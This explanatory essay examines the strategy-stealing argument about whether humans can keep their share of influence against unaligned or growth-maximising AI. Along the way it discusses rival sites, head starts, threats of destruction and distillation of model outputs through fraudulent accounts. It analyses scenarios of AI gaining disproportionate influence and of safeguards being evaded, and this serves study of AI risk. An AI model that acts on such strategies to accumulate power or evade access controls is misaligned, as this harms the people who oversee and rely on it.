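# Rival physical positions and non-rival knowledge in the strategy-stealing argument

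## The strategy-stealing argument and the difference between copying and occupying

Two owners can run the same computer program at the same time, but they cannot both build on the same plot of land. The strategy-stealing argument concerns who will hold influence in a world of very capable artificial intelligence, and it relies on strategies being shareable in the way programs are. According to the argument, a group that starts with a given share of the world's resources can keep roughly that share, because it can use any plan that a competitor uses to gain influence. Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), set the argument out in 2019.

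Copying a plan takes nothing away from its first user, but many of the things people plan to obtain can serve only one holder at a time. A latecomer who copies a plan perfectly may find that the power site, the chip factory's output or the satellite's place in orbit is already taken. How much this matters determines whether people who each have an obedient AI, but spend part of their wealth on human welfare and caution, could catch up with competitors who moved first and care only about growth.

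### Rival goods, non-rival goods and excludability

Economists call a good rival if one party's use of it prevents another from using it at the same time, and non-rival if any number of parties can use it at once. A good is excludable if its owner can keep others from using it, which is a separate property. Paul Romer's *Endogenous Technological Change* (1990) treats rivalry as depending only on the technology, and excludability as depending on both the technology and the law. A program's code, for example, becomes excludable when the law forbids copying it or the owner encrypts it. Romer's example of a rival good that is not effectively excludable is a space in a shopping-centre car park, where enforcement would cost more than the space is worth.

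The two properties combine into four kinds of good:

| | Excludable | Hard to exclude |
|---|---|---|
| **Rival** | An AI chip in a company's data centre | Groundwater that several data centres pump from one aquifer for cooling, where nobody enforces limits |
| **Non-rival** | The weights of a trained AI model (the numbers that encode what it has learned) on the developer's guarded servers | A training method in a published paper |

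Secrecy can keep a program from a competitor, just as a fence can keep the competitor off a site. If the secret leaks, the owner still has the program, but a competitor that takes the site deprives the owner of it. Secrecy can delay copying, perhaps for a long time, but the delay does not use up the program.

Romer also distinguished a design from a human skill such as the ability to add. The skill is rival because it is tied to a body. A person who can add cannot be in two places at once, and training a second person costs as much as training the first. Copying a design costs almost nothing compared with creating it. A design also has to be stored on something, such as paper or a disk, but Romer answered that his argument only requires copying to be nearly free. AI turns some skills into designs in Romer's sense, because a skill that exists as software can be copied without paying for training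 again. Each running copy still needs a chip and electricity, which are as rival as the human body.

Romer used the distinction to explain economic growth, and he illustrated it with a firm that makes disk drives. The firm spends 10,000 hours of engineering time designing a 20-megabyte drive, then makes 100,000 drives a year with a $10 million factory and 100 workers. To make 200,000 a year, it must build a second factory and hire another 100 workers, but it can use the same design in both factories. If the firm had instead spent 20,000 hours designing a 30-megabyte drive that the same factory could make, doubling every input, including engineering hours, would yield 200,000 of the larger drives a year, with three times the original total storage.

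In symbols, let A stand for the stock of ideas, X for the full list of rival inputs (buildings, workers, materials, land) and F(A, X) for output. For any multiple λ greater than 1, duplicating the rival inputs gives

F(A, λX) = λF(A, X),

and because better ideas also raise output,

F(λA, λX) > λF(A, X).

Economists describe this as constant returns to the rival inputs and increasing returns to ideas and rival inputs together. In *Paul Romer*, a review of the work for which Romer shared the 2018 Nobel prize in economics, Jones (2019) points out that one more computer makes one worker more productive, whereas the code for the first spreadsheet could do the same for any number of workers.

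The equation for constant returns also gives an economic version of the strategy-stealing argument, although neither economist used it that way. Suppose a group holds a share s of every rival input and knows everything its competitors know. If no factory is too large to divide, the group's output is F(A, sX) = sF(A, X), which is exactly a share s of the total. One per cent of the chips, land and power, used with the best available design, yields one per cent of the output. This result does not depend on the group's aims or on when it started.

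That result depends on two conditions. The group must have access to the design, which it may not if the design is excludable. It must also hold, or be able to buy, its share of each rival input, including the scarce ones. Romer remarked that his conclusion about F holds even if some item in X cannot in fact be duplicated, and for a theory of growth that is correct. Jones imagines a second factory built across the street from the first, but a firm that is trying to catch up can build there only if the lot is vacant.

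### Christiano's argument

Christiano began with a world in which unaligned AI, meaning AI with aims that its human makers did not intend, controls 1% of all resources and humans control the other 99%. One would hope that at least 99% of the universe's resources then go, in expectation, to things that humans like. The argument for this hope has four steps:

1. Divide the humans into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the unaligned AI.
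2. Suppose that each group acquires influence as effectively as the AI does.
3. The world now contains 100 parties in the same position, so by symmetry each should end up with the same influence, about 1%.
4. The 99 human groups together end up with 99%.

The argument depends almost entirely on step 2. That step requires what Christiano called the strategy-stealing assumption, which holds that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to shape the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous strategy that wins them a similar amount of flexible influence. "Stealing" here means imitating.

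Influence is flexible if its holder can decide later what to use it for. An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible (the field's stock example of an alien goal) knows from the start what its resources are for. Humans do not yet know what they want in the long run, so a copied strategy helps them only if they can choose later how to use what it gains them. Christiano imagines a world in which every sufficiently smart AI inevitably wants to make paperclips. Building a smart AI there would be an excellent plan for somebody who likes paperclips, but useless to anybody else. For this reason, he listed failure to align AI first among the ways the strategy-stealing assumption could fail.

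He expected the assumption to hold for ordinary resource gathering because an aligned AI can copy an unaligned AI's business strategy in every detail except which bank account receives the money. This argument is persuasive as long as the things the unaligned AI bought with its money are still for sale.

Other strategies are harder to copy. Someone might gain influence by dealing preferentially with people who share their values. A competitor can copy this only if its own values are at least as common, so a majority can copy the strategy from a minority but not vice versa. A parliament might also have obscure rules that allow a manoeuvre favouring one set of values, with no equivalent for the others. Christiano thought that imitation might then be possible only for whole groups, which would need the option of setting up a different parliament, and he was unsure that even this would work.

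He offered the assumption as a reasonable default, without claiming a proof, and listed eleven ways it could fail. He concluded that it is not really true, but close enough that one can reason as if it held and then examine the exceptions. He added that a large majority does not have to rely on imitation, since it can prevent a minority from doing something harmful. Some of his readers went through the same exceptions and concluded that the assumption fails too often to be worth keeping.

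### Taylor's theorem about coalitions

Christiano took the symmetry step from Jessica Taylor's *Strategies for coalitions in unit-sum games*, which proves a version of it for an abstract game. Each of n players picks an action from the same set. Some fact about the world, which the players may not know, also affects the result. Each player receives a nonnegative share, and the shares add up to 1, hence "unit-sum". The game is symmetric, meaning that who a player is doesn't affect their share, so if two players swap actions, they also swap shares.

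Taylor showed that in any such game a coalition with at least (k − 1)/k of the players, for a whole number k greater than 1, can secure at least (k − 1)/k of the shares in expectation, whatever the unknown fact turns out to be. Christiano's case is k = 100. The proof is short:

- The coalition divides itself into k − 1 teams, each as large as the rival group. Any players left over may do as they like.
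- Each team plays the rival's own policy. If the rival chooses its actions at random, each team makes its own independent draw from the same distribution.
- Nothing in a symmetric game distinguishes a team from the rival, so each team expects the same share as the rival does.
- There are now k groups with equal expected shares, and together they cannot receive more than 1. The rival therefore expects at most 1/k, and the coalition gets the rest.

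The teams act separately, so the coalition needs coordination only within each team and does not have to be better organised than its small rival. This answers a worry about the real case, in which 99% of humanity would be much harder to organise than one AI.

The theorem guarantees that a group keeps its share only if the group is a majority, so the slogan "everyone keeps their share" overstates the result. Taylor also constructed a symmetric game in which the players who choose the most popular action divide everything among themselves. If a majority privately agrees on an action picked at random from many options, it takes almost all the shares, because outsiders can only guess which action it chose. A group with less than half of the players therefore has no general guarantee of getting anything, and this would include people with humane aims if they started out as the minority.

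The guarantee for majorities rises in steps. A coalition with half of the players can secure half of the shares, and the guarantee next rises when the coalition has two-thirds of the players. A commenter on the post pointed out that this cannot be improved in general, because in some symmetric games coalitions just short of two-thirds get no more than half of the shares.

The coalition must also know what its rival is doing in a form it can use, which Taylor called a major problem. In the real world, the right action for gaining resources depends on facts about the agent, such as its location, but the actions in her game do not include this context. She suggested reading them as "ways of turning one's context into a resource-gathering strategy", and admitted that it is not obvious how to extract these from another agent's behaviour. Suppose a rival has bought the land next to a hydroelectric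 dam. The coalition cannot copy the purchase literally, because that land now has an owner. It has to work out the rule behind the purchase and apply it elsewhere, and the theorem does not establish whether another site would be as good.

### When every AI obeys its owner

In Christiano's version the opponent is an unaligned AI. Suppose instead that engineers solve the alignment problem, and every AI does what its principal wants, where a principal is the person or organisation whose instructions it carries out. The principals could still compete, because they may want different things. In *Video and transcript of talk on "Can goodness compete?"*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) distinguishes labour, the values that direct it, and the things valued. When parents hire a guard to protect their children, the guard supplies the labour, the parents' care directs it, and the children are what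 they value. Carlsmith expects human labour to become hopelessly uncompetitive with AI labour. Human values could still compete if an AI as capable as anyone else's earned resources on a person's behalf and the person then spent them as she liked.

Carlsmith separates two handicaps that might hold such a person back. One is the extra difficulty of getting an AI to pursue the intended goal at all, which a solution to alignment removes. The other comes from the content of the goal. A principal has fewer options if they refuse to lie or steal, have frail human bodies to protect, or stop to think about whether a profitable plan causes suffering. A solution to alignment leaves this second handicap in place, because an AI that obeys such a principal perfectly will observe the same restraints.

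The contest is then between a human-centred principal, which spends part of its resources on human welfare, caution or reflection, and a growth maximiser, which reinvests everything in gaining more resources. Carlsmith called the growth maximiser's values "locust-like", though he said later in the talk that he regretted the label. Such values are a harder problem for the argument than those of a paperclip maximiser. Someone who wants to maximise happiness can do everything a paperclip maximiser does until the last step, then make something other than paperclips from the resources. A growth maximiser has no last step, so it can burn most of what it holds if that makes it slightly faster, whereas anyone with a use for the resources would want to save them.

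Bargaining is of limited help against a party that values expansion for its own sake, because that party loses by slowing down and has no reason to sign an agreement. Two countries in an arms race, by contrast, would both prefer smaller arsenals, so they have something to negotiate about. Carlsmith judged that the strategy-stealing assumption may well fail against expansionist values. He left open how much speed a competitor could gain by wasting resources and how likely anyone is to hold values that extreme.

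Even a milder difference in aims changes each side's share of influence. Christiano considered an AI with 1% of the world's resources that devotes all of them to the long-run future, while the humans devote a tenth of their 99%. The AI then supplies 1% of the world's resources to that future and the humans 9.9%, which gives the AI about 9% of the influence over it; Christiano rounded this to 10%. The result is the same if the AI is obedient and its owner is the one who cares only about the long run. He thought the loss would happen only once, because the humans' long-run savings can grow as fast as the AI's holdings, and that a majority might win some of it back by taxing savers. The first reply assumes that late savings can buy into the same opportunities as early ones, which is easy to believe for a program but much less so for a plot of land.

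### Hex and the origin of the name

The phrase "strategy-stealing" comes from the mathematics of board games. The mathematician Piet Hein invented one such game, Hex, in 1942, and John Nash rediscovered it some years later. Two players take turns placing stones on a rhombus of hexagonal cells, usually eleven to a side. Each player owns one pair of opposite edges and tries to join them with an unbroken chain of stones. Stones never move and never leave the board. A draw is impossible because a full board always contains a chain for exactly one player.

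Around 1949, Nash wrote down a proof by contradiction that the first player can always win at Hex. Hex is finite, involves no luck or hidden information, and cannot end in a draw, so one of the two players must have a winning strategy. Suppose it is the second player. The first player can then place a stone anywhere, disregard it, and follow the second player's winning strategy from then on. If that strategy calls for the cell where the spare stone already lies, the first player places another stone anywhere and carries on. An extra stone is never a disadvantage in Hex, so the first player wins. Both players cannot have a guaranteed win, so the second player has no winning strategy and the first player must have one.

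The proof requires that both players have the same moves available with the same results, and that an extra move is never a disadvantage. Chess does not meet the second requirement, because in some positions the player to move would rather pass. The proof also doesn't show what the winning strategy is. Taylor's coalition has to obtain a real strategy, while the one Nash's first player borrows turns out not to exist.

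Christiano's argument shares with Nash's the idea that one party can put itself in another's place, but little else. Taylor's players all move at the same time, and the conclusion is that everybody in a large enough coalition keeps a proportionate share. In Hex, the conclusion is that the first player can always win. The cells are rival goods, since a stone on a cell keeps the opponent out of it for the rest of the game. The second player can know every strategy the first player knows and will still lose to perfect play. Players usually correct for this with a swap rule, which lets the second player switch sides after the opening move and take over the first stone, so the first player has a reason not to open on too strong a cell.

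## When does a scarce site break the argument?

In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Christiano (2019) gave the example of an AI that copies a competitor's business strategy, then added, "The same seems true for most kinds of resource gathering." The resources people gather are often rival, but his generalisation can hold even when two parties want the same site. Rivalry often does the argument no harm and can even help the people Christiano hoped would keep their share.

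### Sites that already have owners

Suppose a country has 100 sites suitable for large power stations. A growth maximiser owns one and human-centred principals own the other 99. The sites are part of each party's starting resources, so anyone applying the argument has already counted them. Even if the growth maximiser learns everything the others know about running a power station, it will still have only one site. To get a second, it must buy one or take one by force.

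A lead in knowledge gives much weaker protection than possession of a scarce site. If the human-centred principals were ahead only because of a better turbine design, a single leak could end their lead. Rivalry over a site favours whoever already holds it, whatever they want it for. In Christiano's starting position, humans hold 99% of everything, so the holders are mostly human.

The growth-theory equation F(A, sX) = sF(A, X) fits this case, but it leaves out how a group came to hold its share s of the rival inputs and doesn't cover sites that nobody holds yet.

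### Four conditions

A rival good causes trouble for the argument when it also meets at least one of these conditions:

- **(a)** Nobody owns it yet, and it goes to whoever arrives first.
- **(b)** It is indivisible, so a group cannot hold a small part of it and get a small part of the benefit.
- **(c)** Holding it makes further claims easier.
- **(d)** Its owner cannot or will not sell it.

An unclaimed site is not part of anyone's starting share, so who gets it depends on the rule for allocating it. If a government auctions such sites, a group with 1% of the money can expect to win about 1% of them by value, and shares stay roughly the same. If sites go to whoever claims them first, arriving early matters more than having money. A latecomer can copy the strategy of claiming quickly, but only for the sites that are left.

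Indivisibility is easier to deal with. One per cent of a dam site generates no electricity, but a hundred equal groups could own the dam together and divide the power. They could also draw lots, which Christiano proposed as one way for human groups to concentrate their influence. If each group pays a hundredth of the cost and one winner takes the site, each group's expected share is the same as before, although 99 groups get nothing. He added that groups could set resources aside for a later lottery and bargain over what to do with the universe before they know who will win. All of this has to happen before somebody takes the site, because a party that already has it gains nothing by entering a draw.

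A port meets condition (c) if every piece of construction equipment has to come through it. So does a power station that powers the factories making parts for the next power station. An early lead in such sites grows with the leader's holdings, whereas a lead in ordinary sites stays the same size.

Sale matters because it lets a latecomer trade other resources for a site it missed. The law can prevent a sale, for example by making a permit non-transferable. The owner's aims can also prevent one, since a growth maximiser will sell a site only if the price buys it more growth elsewhere.

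### A two-year head start

The numbers in this example are invented. A growth maximiser starts two years before a human-centred principal, and the two are otherwise equal. They have equally capable AI and equal budgets, and for now they put the same amount into the race.

If they are competing over a design, the latecomer copies it on arrival. It has lost two years' use of it, but from then on it works with the same design as its competitor.

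Suppose there are 10 equal sites that go to whoever claims them first, and each principal can claim two a year. The growth maximiser has four by the time the latecomer arrives. They split the remaining six equally over the next year and a half, so the final count is 7 to 3. With 100 sites, the growth maximiser again claims four before the latecomer arrives, they split the other 96 equally, and the final count is 52 to 48.

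| What they compete for | Growth maximiser | Human-centred principal |
|---|---|---|
| A design that anyone can copy | Full use | Full use, two years later |
| 10 sites, two claims a year each | 7 | 3 |
| 100 sites, two claims a year each | 52 | 48 |
| 10 sites, holdings double yearly | 8 | 2 |
| 100 sites, holdings double yearly | 80 | 20 |

For steady claiming there is a simple formula. If each principal claims r sites a year, a head start of h years in a race for N sites gives the early mover a share of

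1/2 + rh/(2N),

as long as rh is no greater than N. The lead is always rh sites, so it matters less as the number of sites rises.

The formula also shows that faster claiming helps the early mover, even when both parties have the same technology. If each could claim four sites a year from the start, the growth maximiser would have eight of the ten before the latecomer arrived, and the result would be 9 to 1. Copying the faster method does not help the latecomer here, because the growth maximiser has already used it for two years while nobody else was claiming sites.

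The last two rows of the table add condition (c). Each principal begins with one site, and its holdings then double every year because each site yields enough to claim another. After two years the growth maximiser has four sites and the latecomer has just claimed its first. Both then double at the same pace, so the ratio stays at 4 to 1 until the sites run out, however many there are (provided there are at least five). The size of the gap depends on how the head start compares with the doubling time. If holdings doubled every six months, a two-year head start would allow four doublings and the ratio would be 16 to 1. If they doubled every ten years, the growth maximiser would end up with only about 53% of the sites.

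One could defend the strategy-stealing argument by measuring the latecomer's share only from the day it claims its first site. On that day it holds one of the five claimed sites, and it ends up with a fifth, so strategy-stealing works perfectly from then on. In the steady race for ten sites, the latecomer even improves its position, from none of the four claimed sites to three of the ten. This defence is correct, but it leaves out most of the latecomer's loss, which came before that day.

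### What a sale changes

So far the two principals could not trade. Suppose now that they can, that a site yields an income of 1 a year indefinitely, and that investors can earn 5% a year elsewhere. A buyer will pay up to 20 for the site, because 5% of 20 is 1. At that price, the latecomer can buy as many sites as it can afford and earn the same 5% as elsewhere. The latecomer is no longer excluded, but it has to pay for a site that the early mover claimed for free.

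How much this reduces the latecomer's share of wealth depends on how much other wealth there is. After the 7 to 3 race, the growth maximiser is ahead by four sites, worth 80. If each principal also has other wealth of 1,000, their totals are 1,140 and 1,060, a split of about 52% to 48%. If each has other wealth of only 20, the totals are 160 and 80, and the growth maximiser is twice as rich. Scarce sites that are for sale threaten the argument only to the extent that they make up a large part of all wealth.

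Two things can weaken this remedy. One is a site that helps its owner claim others, so that the income from owning it grows. If next year's income is 1 and it then grows at a yearly rate g, the price is

1/(0.05 − g).

At 4% growth the price is 100. At 5% or more the sum has no limit and no finite offer would satisfy the owner, so a site that keeps producing further claims may not be for sale at any price. No holding can grow forever when the number of sites is finite, but the price could still be more than any latecomer can pay.

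The other is a difference in patience. Suppose the growth maximiser discounts future income at only 2% a year, while a human-centred principal discounts it at 5%. The same site, with its constant income of 1, is then worth 50 to the growth maximiser and 20 to the human-centred principal. Both would agree to a sale at any price between those figures, so a free market would move sites from human-centred owners to the growth maximiser without anybody being cheated. Whether the sellers lose influence in the long run depends on what they do with the money.

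### Firms that entered a market first

Researchers in business strategy have studied similar races under the name of first-mover advantage, meaning a benefit that comes from acting earlier and not from acting better. Lieberman and Montgomery (1988), in *First-Mover Advantages*, reviewed the literature and found three main sources of such a benefit:

- Technological leadership, which a firm gains from experience in production or by winning a race for a patent.
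- Pre-emption of scarce assets, such as physical resources and other inputs to production.
- Switching costs, which buyers pay if they leave the first brand for a later one.

Pre-empting scarce assets is the business version of the race for ten sites, and later evidence suggests that it gives a smaller advantage than the arithmetic implies. In his 2010 encyclopedia entry *first mover advantage*, Lieberman listed raw materials, geographical locations and even places in consumers' minds among the things an early entrant can take, but judged that taking them "seldom confers a large advantage in practice". He gave no figures for that judgement, though studies of first movers in general point the same way.

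UCLA Anderson Review's *How First-Mover Advantage, Once Unquestioned, Lost Its Grip on Entrepreneurs* describes several studies of first-mover advantage. Golder and Tellis found in 1993 that nearly half of market pioneers had failed and been overlooked by researchers, so many supposed pioneers in earlier samples were really followers. VanderWerf and Mahon reported in 1997 that studies measuring success by market share were far more likely to find a benefit from pioneering. When they excluded those studies and a few others with questionable designs, they found no evidence of a benefit. In 2003, Boulding and Christen concluded that going first lowered long-term profits on average.

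Followers do well partly because knowledge is non-rival. Lieberman explained that they can free-ride on the pioneer's spending on research and on teaching customers about the product, and can wait until the industry has settled on a standard design. Similarly, a growth maximiser that claims four sites before anyone knows what makes a good one may end up with two bad ones, whereas a latecomer can see which sites worked.

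These findings support Christiano up to a point, but they come from conditions that favored latecomers. Firms can usually rent or buy premises, and a bankrupt pioneer's assets go on sale. Pioneers also often fail because they misjudge what customers will want, which is a smaller risk for the owner of a site already known to be valuable. The studies compare profits, survival or market share within particular industries, and none covers a party that claims a whole class of sites and never sells.

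Market conditions also matter. Suarez and Lanzolla, whose work UCLA Anderson Review also describes, concluded that pioneers have better prospects where both the market and its technology change slowly. Consistent with this, a later study of European mobile phone companies found that the pioneers of second-generation networks lost their advantages in profit and market share when the third generation arrived. Fast technical progress might therefore make some early claims worthless. It would do less harm to claims whose value doesn't depend on a particular technology, which may include a supply of electricity.

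Lieberman now advises giants to follow quickly rather than late, and says small start-ups have little choice but to pioneer. Human-centred principals who begin with 99% of the world's resources are in the giant's position.

### A slower pace compared with a later start

The head-start example assumed that the human-centred principal puts all its resources into the race, although by definition it spends some of them elsewhere. Christiano lists this difference as the eleventh possible failure of the argument, in which an AI with 1% of the world's resources ends up with about 10% of the influence over the long-run future.

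His view that the loss happens only once depends on the humans leaving their long-run savings to grow. If they paid for their other needs out of the yearly return, they would keep falling behind. Suppose two equal funds both earn 5%, but the owner of one spends a fifth of the return each year, so that fund grows at 4%. After a century the other fund is 2.6 times as large, and the gap keeps widening.

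A race for unclaimed sites makes even a one-time difference between the principals permanent. Suppose both start on the same day, but the growth maximiser claims two sites a year and the human-centred principal claims one, because it spends half its budget on welfare. The growth maximiser ends up with 20 of 30 sites, or 200 of 300. Having more sites reduces the effect of a late start but not of a slower pace. If the human-centred principal decides to save more after all the sites are claimed, it can get more only by buying them from their holders.

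Wei Dai, a frequent participant in discussions of AI alignment, called the one-time description "too glib". He argued that people might conclude on reflection that they should have given the long run much more weight, and that even a single loss could then deprive them of much of what the universe had to offer. Christiano replied that he also worried about people not understanding or caring about the long-term future, and especially that they might hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed a good idea at the time.

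Scruples can also slow a principal down. Christiano noted that people may care about how they acquire resources as well as how they spend them, so a competitor without such preferences could pull ahead. He thought that if these preferences are strong, strategy-stealing probably fails unless the majority agrees to crush anyone unscrupulous. He expected the effect to be small because most of what people want in the short term is compatible with defending themselves and gathering resources, but he was not confident about this.

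### Is a copier always one move behind?

One reader of Christiano's post objected that copying inherently comes too late. He imagined two gunfighters with equal reactions, one of whom plans to copy the other's strategy. By the time the copier recognises the strategy as "shoot first", he has lost. The reader also argued that in Gomoku, a game in which players try to get five stones in a row, weaker players who are tempted to mirror a stronger opponent's moves always lose because they stay one move behind.

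Another reader answered that the assumption requires only that when one side has a good strategy, an equally good one exists for the other. It doesn't require either side to play by copying the other. Nash's proof about Hex likewise shows that a winning strategy exists, and the proof doesn't rely on a player imitating an opponent's moves.

This answer covers the gunfighters, since either could have decided before the duel began to shoot first, but it doesn't cover a head start. Once the growth maximiser holds four of the ten sites and goes on claiming two a year, an equally fast latecomer can get at most three, whatever its plan. Both parties had an equally good strategy available before the race, but the latecomer no longer has one in the second year.

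Failing to notice a competitor's plan has the same effect as starting late. In the comments on Christiano's post, Wei Dai asked what would happen if a user did not realise that some resource, such as control of strategic locations, was valuable. Christiano replied that the user doesn't need to work this out alone. If the user expects other agents' resources to prove more useful, an aligned AI would do better by the user's own standards if it gathered the same resources. Wei Dai answered with the example of a chess game against a superhuman AI, in which a player may know that the opponent is taking up better positions but be unable to do anything about it except let his own AI make every move.

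An obedient AI with broad instructions could claim sites without waiting for its principal to understand each one. Some human-centred principals would accept that, but others want an obedient AI so that they can think before it acts. Taking a month to think delays a design by a month, but it may let a rival permanently claim a site.

The reader who imagined the gunfighters was mainly worried about a competitor that destroys everyone else in a single surprise attack, leaving nobody to copy it. The majority could strike first only if it knew the competitor existed, and a small group planning such an attack would begin by hiding. A defender of Christiano's post replied that it had already discussed such cases under human fragility, recklessness and the things people want besides influence. Shares of resources are a poor guide to the outcome of such an attack, because the attacker doesn't need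 to outgrow anyone.

### When both sides can lose

Dividing ten sites is a unit-sum game, the only kind that Taylor's theorem about coalitions covers. Wei Dai devised a small game to show what can happen otherwise. Two players, A and B, compete for a prize that at most one of them can win, and they value the possible outcomes as follows:

| Outcome | Value to A | Value to B |
|---|---|---|
| A wins | 3 | 0 |
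| B wins | 2 | 3 |
| Both lose | 0 | 0 |

A moves first and has a button. Pressing it ends the game, with a 60% chance that A wins and a 40% chance that both lose. A can also surrender, which gives B the win, or pass the button to B. B then has the same options, with a 60% chance of winning if it presses. If both pass, each has a 50% chance of winning.

The way to solve the game is to start with B's decision. Pressing is worth 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 to B and passing is worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, so B will press if it gets the chance. A can predict this and compares its own options:

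- Press: 0.6 × 3 = 1.8.
- Pass, after which B presses: 0.6 × 2 = 1.2.
- Surrender: 2.

A surrenders. B wins with certainty and nobody touches the button.

A had the same button as B but lost because it would rather see B win than risk a disaster in which both lose. B has no such preference about A. If A placed no value on B's victory, it would press at once and win 60% of the time. With the other values unchanged, A surrenders whenever B's victory is worth more than 1.8 to it. The players move in turn, unlike those in Taylor's theorem, but going first does not handicap A, because if B went first, it would press immediately and A's expected payoff would fall from 2 to 1.2.

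The values in the table add up to 3 if A wins, 5 if B wins and 0 if both lose, so the game is not unit-sum. In a unit-sum game the total is always the same, so neither player can threaten to destroy it. Christiano described the problem of such threats with larger groups. If 1% of agents threaten to destroy the world unless they get half of it, the other 99% cannot usefully copy the threat. He had no firm view of how serious this was, but could imagine it being a big deal.

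One defender of the assumption replied to Wei Dai that once alignment is almost completely solved, people who care mainly about long-run resources are in something close to a unit-sum game, with a few exceptions such as a physical catastrophe that destroys everything. The defender also expected negotiation to prevent most waste. Wei Dai pointed out that negotiation is easy in the button game too. The players reach an outcome that neither can improve without hurting the other, and the more cautious player still gives up the prize. He added that war can shrink the total, and argued that the mere possibility of war gives the more reckless side an advantage.

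Carlsmith regards failures of strategy-stealing as a deeper threat to good values than competition that only shrinks the total. The race for ten sites is a failure of strategy-stealing, since it destroys nothing and still leaves the latecomer with three. The two problems can occur together. If a growth maximiser can credibly threaten to wreck a site, a human-centred principal that cares about the people living nearby may hand over a site it already owns. The fact that only one party can hold a site then no longer protects the owner.

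## Model weights, training methods and data

The strategy-stealing argument is strongest for AI software, because software is non-rival. If latecomers could obtain the leader's software whenever they liked, they could use their chips, land and power as well as the leader uses its own. They do obtain much of it, but usually some months later, and the delay depends on which part of the leader's knowledge they try to copy.

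### Four things to copy

A model's weights are a file. Some developers publish this file, which makes the model open-weight. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute in July 2026, notes that a developer can never withdraw an open-weight release, because people can go on sharing copies and running them on private machines. Other developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell answers through an online interface, so customers use the model without possessing it. Like a landlord with a building, the owner of a closed model can raise the price, turn customers away or keep the best version for itself.

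Unless somebody steals the weights, a latecomer gets them only if the owner publishes them, and owners change their minds. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay by Anson Ho for a research group that tracks AI progress, gives examples in both directions. Meta argued publicly for open models in 2024 and later backed away from them. The Chinese company Baidu gave up its commitment to closed models after a competitor, DeepSeek, published the weights of its successful R1 model.

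Theft may be getting easier, because tools for breaking into computers are getting cheaper and people can copy those too. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a page that collects the group's findings, lists an October 2026 report on GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The model turned Firefox security fixes that had not yet reached users into working attacks on six releases of the browser, for roughly $1,000 each. Developers presumably protect their weights better than a browser protects a laptop, so this is weak evidence about theft of weights. Anyone who obtains the weights, by theft or otherwise, still needs chips to run them.

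Training methods spread through published papers, but a competitor can often work one out from much less. Ho suggests that a breakthrough at one company shows others that it is possible, so they work to reproduce it. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model (one that works through a problem at length before it answers), several other developers followed within months. Epoch estimates that DeepSeek used about 4 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train its reasoning model, R1, compared with a speculative 4 × 10²⁵ for o1. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, although little about it was public.

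Copying a method still takes more work than copying a file, because the follower has to run experiments to find out which of the leader's ideas matter. Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu AI (also called Z.ai), use much more computing power on experiments than on their final training runs. Ho adds that even a follower who learned the whole method on the day a model came out would need perhaps three months to train its own, and the leader would keep improving in the meantime.

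Some methods are also worth more to whoever has more chips. The Transformer, the network design behind modern language models, improves efficiency more in larger training runs. The growth-theory equation F(A, sX) = sF(A, X) assumes that a design works equally well at every scale. If the design works better at larger scales, a group with 1% of the chips will get less than 1% of the output, even when it knows everything the leader knows.

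Training data is also non-rival. Epoch AI found that the data developers of open-weight models use per active parameter (a weight that the model uses at a given step) has grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI models, expects open-weight models to stay close behind closed ones in programming, where much code is public and a computer can check whether an answer works. Companies keep other data to themselves, such as records of what customers asked a model to do and whether they were satisfied.

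The research team's skill, including its sense of which experiments are worth running, is harder to copy, and Romer classed such skill as rival. A researcher who leaves OpenAI for the French company Mistral AI can explain OpenAI's methods there, and OpenAI will still know them, but she can no longer run experiments at OpenAI. Researchers also move to the leading companies, so hiring can widen a lead as well as close it. Ho estimates that early-career pay at OpenAI and Anthropic is about $350,000 a year, around twice what DeepSeek pays even after adjusting for purchasing power.

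### Learning from a competitor's answers

A follower can acquire some of a model's abilities without its weights or training method by training another model on its answers. This is called distillation, and developers routinely use it to make cheaper models from their own large ones. A model distilled from DeepSeek's R1, with 7 billion active parameters, about a fifth as many as R1, came close to R1's score on a set of mathematics problems (92.8% against 97.3%) but fell well short on graduate-level science questions (49.1% against 71.5%).

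Ho weakly guesses that distillation lets a follower reach a given level of general ability with several times less computing power, but he doubts this is enough to make up for a tenfold shortage. Distilled models may do well on popular tests and worse elsewhere, and they seem to need long trial-and-error training of their own before they can reason well in many settings. Distillation requires only a modest amount of text. About 4 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) are enough to distil R1, and Ho thinks MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Anthropic's model Claude.

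According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), three Chinese developers held more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million, Moonshot AI for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the developers went through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

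OpenAI made a similar complaint to the US House Select Committee on China, according to Just Security. It said that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and systematically harvested its models' outputs. None of the three companies that Anthropic accused had responded publicly when TechInformed covered the story. Anthropic relied largely on its own records to identify them. It also competes with them and supports American limits on chip exports, which it said the campaigns undermined, so its account is not neutral.

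Anthropic responded with software that looks for suspicious patterns of use and with stricter checks on new accounts. It is also trying to make Claude's answers less useful for distillation without making them worse for ordinary customers. Unless this works, a leading developer has to choose between selling its model widely, which lets competitors learn from the answers, and restricting sales, which reduces its revenue.

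Developers may also seek legal restrictions. IDC (2026), a market research firm, mentions reports that OpenAI and Anthropic asked the US government to restrict open releases associated with unauthorised distillation. A coalition that included NVIDIA, Microsoft and Meta wrote to policymakers in response to the prospect of restrictions.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

Open-weight models give a rough measure of how long AI capabilities take to reach people who did not develop them. Epoch AI compares them with closed models on an index that combines many tests, and has also published separate results on hacking and visual reasoning. AISI tests only hacking.

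| Measurement | Open-weight models | Months behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general capability, January to May 2026 | The best one on each day | 4 on average |
| AISI, short hacking tasks, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 and 5 |
| AISI, simulated network attacks, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 |
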